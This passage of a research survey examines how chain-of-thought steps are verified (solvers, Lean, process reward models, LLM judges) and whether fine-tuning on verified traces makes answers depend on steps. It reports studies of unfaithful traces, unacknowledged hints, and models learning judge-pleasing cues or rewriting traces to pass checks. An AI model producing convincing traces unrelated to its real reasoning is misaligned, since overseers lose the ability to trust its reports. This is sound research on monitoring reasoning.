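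A verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct one (Jia and colleagues use "completeness" for an unrelated condition). Balcan and colleagues prove that a learner that must avoid soundness mistakes entirely can make far more mistakes in total. Suppose a learner has 1,024 candidate verifiers, one of them perfect, and is told the right answer after each verdict. If it may make both kinds of mistake, it can finish learning with at most 10 mistakes. If it must never accept a wrong step, in some cases it makes 1,023 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps.

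### Calculators and fixed rules

The most rigid verifiers are programs that apply a fixed rule. A calculator can redo every equation in a trace. Other programs can replay the moves of a search algorithm such as A*, which finds shortest routes, or run code the model wrote.

These programs rarely make mistakes on the steps they can check, but they can check few kinds of step. A calculator accepts "12 × 4 = 48" even if 4 is the wrong price for a pen, because it has no access to the price. It cannot check "a dozen pens come to thirty-six pounds" at all, because the sentence contains no equation.

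Rules that compare text can also reject correct work written in an unexpected form. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, measured this on questions about cause and effect. The models had to write expressions such as *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* if someone intervenes to set *X*. Two expressions can look different and still be equal, given a diagram of what causes what. The paper's program, DoVerifier, searches for a sequence of legal rewriting steps that turns one expression into the other.

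Exact matching against a reference marked 58% of Mistral-7B's expressions as correct, and DoVerifier marked 94%. A training filter based on exact matching would have discarded more than a third of that model's valid expressions. The gap was 16 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 2 to 4 points for two instruction-tuned models, which followed the reference format more closely. These were all final expressions, and exact matching would probably do worse on intermediate steps because there are usually many valid ways to write them.

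### Solvers that keep track of earlier steps

A symbolic solver can test a step against what earlier steps have established. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for logic puzzles in which a language model submits one claim per turn, for example that Alice owns the cat. A program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person. If "cat" is still possible for Alice, the program assigns it to her and rules it out for everyone else. If this leaves someone with no possible pet, the program reports a contradiction and the model tries again. If someone has only one option left, the program fills it in.

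Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the program guarantees only that the model's claims are consistent with one another. The table starts with every value open and records accepted claims, not the puzzle's clues, so the model's first claim about a pet will pass even if it contradicts the clues. Later claims can also be made up and still pass if they fit the table.

Claude Haiku, a small commercial model, solved 28 of 35 puzzles from the public benchmark ZebraLogicBench with SymStep, and 34 when the program also hinted at which unknown had the fewest options left. It solved none with ordinary traces, but that figure may be unreliable because the software that extracted answers misread the wordier output of a larger model. On six other puzzles, each run three times, the model succeeded in every run when it received hints but no reports of contradictions, compared with 72% of runs when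 it received only the reports. The model failed when it kept repeating itself without making progress, and it rarely made a contradictory claim. Catching errors therefore seems to have contributed little to the gain.

In SymStep, the program takes the final answer from its table instead of asking the model for one. The answer must therefore follow from the accepted claims, although nobody knows how the model arrived at each claim.

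*VeriCoT* (2025) translates each reasoning step from ordinary prose into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". Z3, a widely used solver, then tests whether the new formula follows from the earlier ones. If it doesn't, the system searches the source text for premises that would support it. A step can fail because it contradicts earlier steps, because the system finds no adequate premise, or because the system can't translate it. A filter that discards every failed step will therefore lose some correct reasoning, since a failed translation isn't evidence of an error.

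Alternatively, the model can write the formal version itself. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates* (2026), the model does this and a prover checks each formal step, though so far only for first-order logic.

### Proof checkers and the translation problem

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, uses a small core program to check every inference, so it almost never accepts a false statement. But the steps in a trace are ordinary sentences, which a language model usually translates into formal statements for Lean to check. Lean cannot check whether the translation means the same thing as the original.

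In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in which Lean verified a different proof from the one they had written. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They wrote a bad proof of this true statement, which wrongly factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the proof.

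The same thing happens in research mathematics. OpenAI proved in 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published Lean code alongside the written paper. Bastounis and colleagues found a written lemma that bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. They argue that Lean verified the theorem but not every step of the written argument. They don't argue that the written lemma is false.

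A translator can also change a statement's meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, which means there is a point *x* where the function is at least as high as at every point *y*. If the translation reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", it becomes the statement that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because *x* can be *y* itself. Current translation systems accept both versions.

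In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured how often translation goes wrong when people write the steps. Their system translated undergraduates' proofs into Lean and returned a verdict on each step. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones. That gap is worrying because the incorrect steps are the ones a verifier most needs to catch. The translating model sometimes silently corrected small mistakes, such as a missing matrix transpose, and Lean then accepted the corrected step.

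When the translation was faithful, LeanSide rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps (4%), often because the student had used an uncommon strategy or had not stated that a symbol stood for a matrix. It accepted only one incorrect step, which it had misclassified as a restatement of a known fact and so never checked. These figures come from students' coursework and a system designed for quick feedback, so error rates on models' traces could be quite different.

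Translating a whole argument faithfully is harder than translating a single claim. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) points out that Lean proofs are built from commands that don't correspond to sentences, and that Lean requires steps people leave out as obvious. It proposes dividing the written proof into segments and translating each one without changing the structure.

One safeguard is to check the translation separately. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a language model to score whether the Lean statement keeps the same objects, direction of implication and role in the argument, and rejects statements that score too low. This probably catches many errors, but the link between the sentence and the formal proof then depends on a language model's judgment, even if the proof itself is certain.

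### Human labels and the models trained on them

Much reasoning doesn't fit a formal language, and even in mathematics, translating it into one is slow. People can judge the steps instead. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to label steps in model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first error. A positive step had to be reasonable as well as correct, and a technically valid but poor suggestion could count as neutral. Human labels can therefore reflect relevance, which the programs above mostly don't check. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

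They used it to train a process reward model, which estimates after each step the probability that the step is correct. The score for a solution is the product of these probabilities:

$$V(\tau\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}V(\tau_t\mid x,\tau_{1:t-1})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps at 0.95 each gives a score of about 0.60. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a large sample gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it gave the right answer to 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. These results are good evidence that step labels help to select right answers. But Lightman and colleagues did not use the reward to train the model that wrote the solutions, and these percentages do not measure how well the step scores locate wrong steps.

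Human labels are expensive, so later projects often generate labels automatically. One method has a model continue from a step several times and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how this method overrates wrong steps when the model later corrects itself and underrates correct steps when the model later makes mistakes.

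Shortcuts make this worse because a model that can do the pens sum in one pass will reach 30 from almost any starting text, so "12 × 3 = 38" scores as well as "12 × 3 = 36". The labels are least informative when the model's answer doesn't depend on its steps, which is the problem that training on verified traces is supposed to fix.

Another replacement uses no step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to reproduce a language model's own ability to find errors.

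Researchers compare such verifiers on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones. A verifier that accepts every solution therefore scores 0. In a comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained with large-scale step supervision, had the best overall result.

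*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models commonly score plausible but wrong steps too high. When a reward model chooses the best of many candidate solutions, drawing more candidates can make up for correct steps it rejects but not for wrong steps it accepts, which limit how good the chosen solution can be.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a step in any subject without special training or translation, but its error rate depends heavily on the task and the prompt, and the available measurements conflict.

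He and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the reference and had it judge the causal expressions. It marked 66% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's expressions as correct, but 88% matched the reference exactly. The judge must therefore have rejected at least 22 of every 100 expressions even though they matched exactly. The figure for Gemma-7B was also at least 22. He and colleagues suspect that the causal diagram in the prompt distracted the judge.

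*AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that judges tend to be too positive about the actions of agents that use tools, and that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking is more so than Gemini 3 Flash Preview. When the judges misclassified a neutral step, they often called it positive. Li and colleagues' survey adds that superficial cues can sway a judge. This is a bigger risk in training than in a one-off evaluation, because a model that is rewarded by a judge may learn to produce those cues.

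### The pens under inspection

Suppose we check five versions of the pens trace, first with a calculator and then with a solver that has the price and the discount as premises. The solver treats each line as a claim about the bill. A third check compares the last line with the answer.

| Steps | Answer | Calculator | Solver | Last line matches answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30 | 30 | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
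| 12 × 4 = 48, 48 − 6 = 42 | 42 | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |
| 12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 | 33 | Accepts | Accepts | No |
| 12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 (the model relied on them) | 30 | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| 12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 (the model ignored them) | 30 | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |

Together, the checks catch every problem except the one in the last row. A better verifier wouldn't catch it either, because the last two rows contain the same text. A verdict can show that the steps are valid, within the limits of the checker and the translation, but not that the model used them.

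A valid step can still be irrelevant, so a detour to calculate the price of 100 pens would also pass. Balcan and colleagues note that their definition doesn't require a step to make progress, and Fadeeva and colleagues found that steps which merely restate the problem can receive high scores. They address this with a second model that predicts whether the solution so far is likely to end in the right answer. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) partly addresses the problem in the check itself by counting a step only if it is valid, consistent with earlier deductions and not already implied by them.

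A verdict also doesn't show that the trace is complete. A powerful checker may even hide gaps by filling them in. Some students using LeanSide wrote down the conclusion without an argument, and the prover found the missing reasoning and verified it, though it added a warning about the jump. Another student discovered that a verified step held only because both sides equalled zero, not for the reason they had in mind. On a problem as easy as the one about the pens, a prover could accept the single line "the bill is £30". A checker that reads only the written steps also can't detect whether a professor's suggestion influenced them if they don't mention it.

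### How verdicts enter training

The simplest use of a verdict is to filter traces before supervised fine-tuning, keeping only those that pass. If a checker wrongly rejects 4% of correct steps, as LeanSide did, and the errors are independent, only about 66% of fully correct ten-step traces survive (0.96<sup>10</sup>). Longer traces are wrongly discarded more often, and so are those that use unusual methods. The model therefore learns from traces that are shorter and more conventional than correct reasoning in general.

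Verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, either for each step or for the whole trace. Wrongly accepted steps are more dangerous here than in filtering, because a filter's mistakes are limited to a fixed set of traces, while a model in reinforcement learning keeps producing new traces and is rewarded for whatever the verifier accepts.

Finally, a model can use a verdict to repair its trace, and the repaired trace can become a training example. SymStep returns the exact contradiction so that the model can revise its claim. He and colleagues told models about possible violations of the causal rules, without showing them the right answer, and asked them once more. The share of correct expressions rose from 73% to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84% to 87% for Gemma-7B, though they caution that simply asking again may explain some of the improvement. Repairs also put faithfulness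 at risk, because a model that already has the answer 30 can keep rewriting its lines until the calculator accepts them. The resulting trace passes every check but had no part in reaching the answer.

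## Supervised fine-tuning on traces known to be correct

Filtering traces before fine-tuning tests the hypothesis most directly, because every trace the model imitates has passed the check. Researchers have run similar tests on mazes, arithmetic and question answering. Most compared training on correct traces with training on deliberately wrong ones by counting how many answers the model got right. Accuracy is informative, but it doesn't measure whether the model used the steps to reach its answers.

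### The procedure and the loss

A team starts with questions whose answers it knows, then obtains traces for them. People can write the traces, a solver can print them as it works, or a language model can produce several per question. A verifier checks each step, and the team discards any trace that has a failed step or whose last line doesn't match the known answer. Many projects skip the step check. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual filter as one that checks only the final answer, so a dataset of "correct" traces may well contain the pens trace with "38".

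The model then trains on what is left. Let *p*, *c* and *a* be the question, trace and answer, as before, and join *c* and *a* into one string *y* of *T* tokens. The loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid p,y_{<t})=\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(c\mid p)}_{\text{writing the steps}}\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(a\mid p,c)}_{\text{writing the answer}}$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. *Skip-Thinking* (2025), a paper on teaching small models to imitate larger ones, also sums the loss over the tokens of the steps and the answer. Each token counts equally, so the answer contributes only a few terms to the sum, out of thousands when the trace is long.

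Only the answer term of the loss concerns the link between the steps and the answer. If the model gives 30 a probability of 0.99, that term is about 0.01, whether the model copied 30 from the last line or took the shortcut. To separate these two routes, training would need examples in which the question points to one answer and the steps to another, but verification removes those examples.

During training, the model also predicts each token from the reference trace rather than from its own output. Verified traces contain no wrong lines, so the training doesn't determine what the model will do when a wrong line such as "46" appears.

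The answer term in the loss does not guarantee that the answer will depend on the trace. *EKLAV* (2026), which compares ordinary trace training with training on the answer's loss alone, confirms that the gradient from the answer's loss reaches the trace tokens through the attention layers, even when those tokens have no loss of their own. The paper adds that this establishes neither causal dependence nor faithfulness. The same gradient also reaches the question, so it can just as easily strengthen a shortcut from the question to the answer that bypasses the trace.

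Models tend to learn whichever route to the answer is easier, and on word problems that may well be copying the last number in the trace. If so, fine-tuning would make the answer depend somewhat on the trace, even though the loss doesn't require it. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

### A search that a program can replay

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran an unusually clean experiment in *Beyond Semantics*. They took the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained it from random weights so that earlier training couldn't affect the result. Each example consisted of a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, followed by a trace and a correct path.

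The traces came from A\*, the search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of squares it has found but not explored and a closed list of squares it has finished with. It repeatedly takes the square *n* from the open list with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where *g* is the number of moves from the start and *h* estimates the number still to go. Here *h* was the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* closes that square, adds its free neighbours to the open list and continues until it closes the goal. Suppose the start is (1, 1) and the goal is (4, 3). The neighbour at (2, 1) is one move from the start and at least four from the goal, so the trace gains the line "create 2 1 c1 c4".

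Because the format is rigid, a program can replay the trace with its own two lists. It rejects a trace that contains a malformed line, enters a wall, creates a square that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a square that isn't on the open list, closes a square twice or never reaches the goal. It also rejects the trace if the model's final path differs from the one the replayed search found. The same check catches the pens trace answered with 33. The researchers scored the path separately and accepted any legal route to the goal, even a roundabout one.

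They built two training sets of 500,000 mazes. One used Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops. The other scattered walls at random, in the style of an earlier maze model called Searchformer. For each set they made a swapped version that kept the mazes and their correct paths but shuffled the traces among the problems, so that each trace was a valid A\* search of some other maze.

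Each row of the table is a kind of test maze, and each column shows the mazes and traces that a model was trained on. The main figures give the percentage of test mazes for which the model found a valid path. The figures in brackets give the percentage of those paths that came with a valid trace, and they are 0 for every swapped model.

| Test mazes | Wilson, no traces | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
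|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

(Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops either. A drunkard's walk carves out caves that do.)

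Traces from the wrong maze helped as much as correct ones, and models trained on them did better in nine of the ten comparisons. When Valmeekam and colleagues retrained the random-wall models from different starting weights, the model trained on swapped traces again did better on all five kinds of maze. Mixing correct and swapped traces worked worse than using either kind alone. With a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy dipped when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered when all were. The researchers conclude that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning.

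They also trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose searches took 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and tested it on mazes with longer searches. When the model found a valid path, its trace was also valid 87.9% of the time within the training range, 61.7% when the search took 3,500 to 4,000 tokens, and 51.8% at 4,000 to 4,500. The last figure is based on only 81 solved mazes out of 500 (16.2%), about 42 of which had valid traces.

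The checker also fails a whole trace for a single error, which makes the model's decline at A\* look steeper than it is. The model still carried out nearly every operation correctly. An operation takes five tokens, so a trace in the middle of the training range has about 450 operations, and one in the longest group has about 850. If errors were independent, a pass rate of 87.9% would correspond to roughly one wrong operation in 3,500, and 51.8% to one in 1,300.

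The errors in the final comparison are more direct evidence about faithfulness. Across the five test sets, 42.6% of the Wilson model's responses passed every check, and another 8.2% contained a flawless search but then gave a path that the search had not found. So in about one in six responses with a flawless search, the answer did not follow from the steps, even though the two agreed in every training example.

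### What later reinforcement learning did

The team then trained each model further on 10,000 new mazes of the same kind it was first trained on. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. The reward depended on the final path.

For the Wilson model, accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, while the validity of its traces barely changed. For the random-wall model, accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That fall overstates the damage a little, because much of it came from new correct paths with invalid traces. Across all responses on the five test sets, the share that passed every check fell from 39.7% to 32.8%. Still, the model had learned to imitate only correct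 searches, and it followed them less closely once only its answers counted. The swapped models also improved, to 99.5% and 98.5% on their own kinds of maze, but still never wrote a valid trace.

### What the swap can and cannot establish

The swapped model usually gives a correct path, even though its written steps describe a different maze and the path cannot follow from them in any sense a reader would recognise. A model can therefore be accurate without using the content of its traces, so a rise in accuracy after trace training is not evidence that a model uses that content.

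The result is much weaker evidence about the model trained on correct traces. Suppose we train one model to do the pens sum in its head while writing lines about some other shop, and another to write the right lines. If the first gets 30, we still don't know how the second reaches its answer. Valmeekam and colleagues intervened on the training data. They did not alter a line of a trained model's trace and check whether the path changed, which Nwadike and colleagues propose as a simple test of whether a model depends on its steps.

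Irrelevant traces may also succeed more easily on mazes than on questions with a one-number answer. The answer to a maze is a long list of squares, so the model can work out part of the path while writing it.

Their own appendix contains a result that sits awkwardly with the main one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model that had already been through ordinary pretraining, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* operations written out in English. On depth-first mazes it solved 78.2% after training on paths alone, 76.6% after swapped traces and 99.3% after correct ones, and every one of those correct paths came with a valid trace. Swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five kinds of maze. Valmeekam and colleagues call this largely consistent with their other results. It is consistent in that the swapped model still beat the original, untuned model by a wide margin. But for this model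 the correct content seems to have mattered, at least on mazes somewhat unlike those it trained on. (On drunkard's walks, correct traces did worse than none, 53.4% against 61.5%.)

### The same swap on arithmetic

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, helps explain the disagreement. The team used iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems. The generator sets which quantities depend on which, so a program can check that each step uses the right inputs and gets the arithmetic right. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23.

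Besides swapping traces between problems, they shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace and left the rest intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because the arithmetic is modulo 23 and multiplying by 0 gives 0.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
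| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped model again has a respectable average on familiar problems, but only because it did well on the short ones. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. A model trained without traces did better. So irrelevant traces didn't help on this task, and both models seem to have relied on a shortcut that failed more often as the problems grew longer.

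The best evidence in these experiments that training on correct traces can make a model depend on them comes from problems with 15 operations. The model trained on correct traces scored 98.8%, while a model of the same size that went straight from question to answer scored 24.7%. It is therefore very unlikely that both used the same shortcut. Writing more text doesn't explain the higher score either, since the swapped model also had more text to write. The inference is indirect because it compares separately trained models, and Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure causal faithfulness.

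The scrambled traces show why an invalid trace shouldn't be counted as unused. No trace from the 10% model passed the checker, yet the model matched the one trained on correct traces. The scrambled text still contained the names and values, and the sentences after it were readable, so the model presumably got the information it needed from them.

The model trained only on correct traces also reached right answers through invalid traces. Among its right answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. In just over half of the invalid traces at 23 operations, the text looked fine on its own and the arithmetic was right. The error in these traces was almost always a step that used the wrong quantity, so a checker could reject them only by comparing the steps with the problem as well as checking the arithmetic.

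Models can also learn the appearance of good reasoning from their training examples. When every training trace computed only the quantities the question needed, 99.9% of the model's own traces at 15 operations did the same. When the training traces computed every quantity, the share fell to 40.2%. A trace without unnecessary computations may therefore reflect the training data more than any selection of relevant quantities by the model.

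### Question answering with wrong facts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, made the same comparison with pretrained models and ordinary language. Their traces had two steps, classifying the question and picking out the facts needed to answer it. In CoTemp, a set of questions about events that overlap in time, a model might have to say where a man worked while he was also employed at a certain university. The correct trace gives the relation as "during" and quotes the line about his job at a museum. For the incorrect trace, the researchers used a wrong relation and irrelevant facts but kept the correct answer.

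The experiments used CoTemp, bAbI (a set of simple reading puzzles from Facebook), and real search queries from Microsoft's MARCO collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.33 | 52.88 | 63.88 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.65 | 39.55 | 45.58 |
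| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.88 | 82.02 | 79.30 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.41 | 95.21 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.41 | 86.17 |

The 11-point advantage for wrong traces in the top row isn't typical. Correct traces did better in four of the seven comparisons, and one of their three losses, Qwen on bAbI, was by three questions out of 376. The largest model showed the opposite result from the two small ones on the same dataset, although Bhambri and colleagues present it as confirmation.

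The column without traces matters more for faithfulness. In five of the seven rows, the model did better when it wrote no steps than when it trained on correct ones. These tasks mostly involve finding a line in a passage, which a model can do in one pass, so it has little need for a trace of any kind and its answers are unlikely to depend on one.

The two training conditions also differed less than intended, because the models often didn't write the kind of trace they were trained on. After training on correct traces, Qwen classified only 47.06% of CoTemp questions correctly. After training on wrong traces, which quote irrelevant facts, Llama-3.2-1B still quoted the right facts 73.62% of the time, and on MARCO both small models quoted the right facts more often after wrong traces than after correct ones.

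Bhambri and colleagues then counted how often right answers came with right traces. On bAbI, after training on correct traces, 71.54% of test questions got a right answer with a wrong trace, and 22.61% got both right. They also tested whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent. The chi-squared statistics were 0.34 for Qwen and 2.93 for Llama, both below the threshold of 3.841, so they concluded that the two are independent.

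That conclusion doesn't follow, because a result below the threshold means only that the data fail to rule out independence. This could also happen if the link is weak or the sample small. For Llama, a statistic of 2.93 or higher would occur about 9% of the time under independence, which is closer to a hint of a link than to proof that there is none. The test also used models trained on examples in which the trace was always wrong and the answer always right, so a missing link there is little evidence of what verified traces would do. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have shown that the steps led to the answer, because an easy question makes both more likely to be right.

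In the study's other half, 100 participants, split into four groups of 25, each rated five examples of one kind of trace on five-point scales. The four kinds were the long traces of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and the two-step correct traces. R1's traces averaged 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental load, while the two-step traces scored between 4.56 and 4.86 on every interpretability question. The order was nearly reversed for the accuracy of models trained on the traces. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the models, and the two-step traces gave the lowest.

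Participants also rated the two-step traces highly for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. But they saw only a question, an answer and some text connecting the two, so they couldn't know why the model had reached it. Their ratings measured how convincing the connection was. A verified trace will usually be rated highly on this measure, whether or not the model used it.

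### The case against reading the steps

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University produced both the maze and the question-answering studies. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) draw on them in the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* to argue that researchers should stop expecting the text before an answer to mean anything to the people who read it.

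The argument is stronger than a list of unfaithful examples because it rests on predictions that failed. If models benefited from the meaning of the steps, traces with the right form and the wrong meaning should have lost most of the benefit, but in the mazes they lost none. If training on correct traces taught the procedure behind them, the traces should have stayed valid on longer problems, as A\*'s do, but they became less valid. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy and sometimes lowered validity. A sensible trace next to a right answer therefore doesn't show that the model reached the answer by following the steps. The sensible appearance also makes people trust the trace. In a study by the same group, showing people a model's trace or a summary of it made them more willing to accept wrong answers.

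On this view, verification makes matters worse because it makes the trace look better without changing how the trace is connected to the answer. People then have more reason to believe, wrongly, that the trace explains the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer checking the answer itself.

They offer an alternative account of why traces help. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *PA* that makes the model more likely to solve it:

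$$P\big(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T+PA),T)\big)>P\big(\mathrm{Sol}(\mathrm{LLM}(T),T)\big)$$

Here LLM(*x*) is what the model writes after the text *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves *T*. Training teaches the model to produce a useful *PA* for each task, but a person need not be able to read it. They call this account speculative. It is also compatible with faithful steps, since "12 × 3 = 36" is useful extra text for a model that then subtracts 6.

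The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It argues that no one can rely on traces having a readable meaning, not that they never do. It also excludes calls to outside tools, which must mean something outside the model to work.

Several of the results above count against the broad version. On familiar Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the valid paths came with traces that were correct in every operation, which is hard to call a loose connection. The swapped models that did best were small, started from random weights and solved one narrow kind of puzzle. On arithmetic, swapped traces were useless on the problems where a trace was most needed. That paper, which Kambhampati co-authored, concludes that the meaning of traces matters for generalisation. The pretrained 8-billion-parameter models did better with correct traces than with wrong ones on CoTemp and on all five kinds of maze.

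Training on correct traces did not keep traces correct on harder problems, and on unfamiliar problems a right answer was weak evidence that the steps were valid. These findings do not settle whether the answers came from the steps. Like the maze study, Bhambri and colleagues' main experiments changed the traces that models trained on, not the ones they wrote. The evidence shows that correct steps and right answers do not always occur together, in training or in output. A model trained on correct traces could still rely on its steps nearly all the time.

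### Structured traces

Other researchers have fine-tuned models specifically for faithfulness and report large gains. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to write traces in labelled sections. The model restates the problem, lists the facts it will use, makes a plan, refers to those sections as it reasons, answers, and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. In the pen example, the list of facts would include the price, the number of pens and the discount.

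Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write such traces for 10,000 mathematics problems and kept the roughly 8,000 that ended in the right answer, without checking the steps. After fine-tuning the model on these traces, they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 problems. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, the right sections in the right order, references to earlier sections and a well-judged confidence score. The model received a third of the reward for references for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appeared in its reasoning section.

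For comparison, they trained "Plain" models on the same amount of data, with ordinary traces and a reward for correctness alone. They then gave each model a hint that a professor had indicated the answer. The score was the share of traces that acknowledged the hint, among cases where a wrong answer became right. The structured models scored higher in all twelve combinations of model size and test set, averaging 88.9% against 70.1% for the Plain models. The paper reports this 18.8-point difference as a gain in faithfulness.

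The improvement is in what the trace discloses. As Sun and colleagues suggest, a section that lists every fact in the prompt will include the professor's hint. In Jia and colleagues' terms, this makes the trace more complete, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the trace. A model could copy the hint into its list of facts, write a derivation, and still take its answer straight from the prompt.

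They also had another language model judge whether the reasoning kept to the stated facts and followed the plan. The smallest structured model passed in at least 90% of cases. This check compares one part of the text with another, so it can't show whether the model relied on its plan.

*FoCus* similarly lists a problem's conditions, grounds the reasoning in them and fine-tunes models on the resulting traces. It compares the fine-tuned models with the original models and with models given special prompts. Across four reasoning benchmarks, it reports gains in average faithfulness of up to 22.95% for DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B, 29.4% for Qwen3-8B and 31.05% for Nemotron-7B. These gains combine the effects of the structure and of further training, and the percentages alone do not show whether answers came to depend on the steps.

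### Structure or verification

Verified traces are nearly always structured. A program can check an A\* search or a chain of equations because the format is strict, and people who prepare text for a checker tend to number the steps, name the quantities and leave out digressions. If a model became more faithful after training on such traces, the cause might be the format rather than the verification. ReFIne supports this possibility, since it raised one measure of faithfulness without any step verification.

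*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) suggests how much the format of training data can affect a model by itself. Misra, Vinod and Dai planted errors in GSM8K solutions and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 versions of the data. Average accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 43.61% to 13.80% as the share of corrupted examples went from none to all. Wrong steps may not explain the whole drop, because two of the three kinds of corruption also taught the model wrong final answers. Wrong steps followed by the right answer did the least harm, and correct steps followed by a wrong answer did the most.

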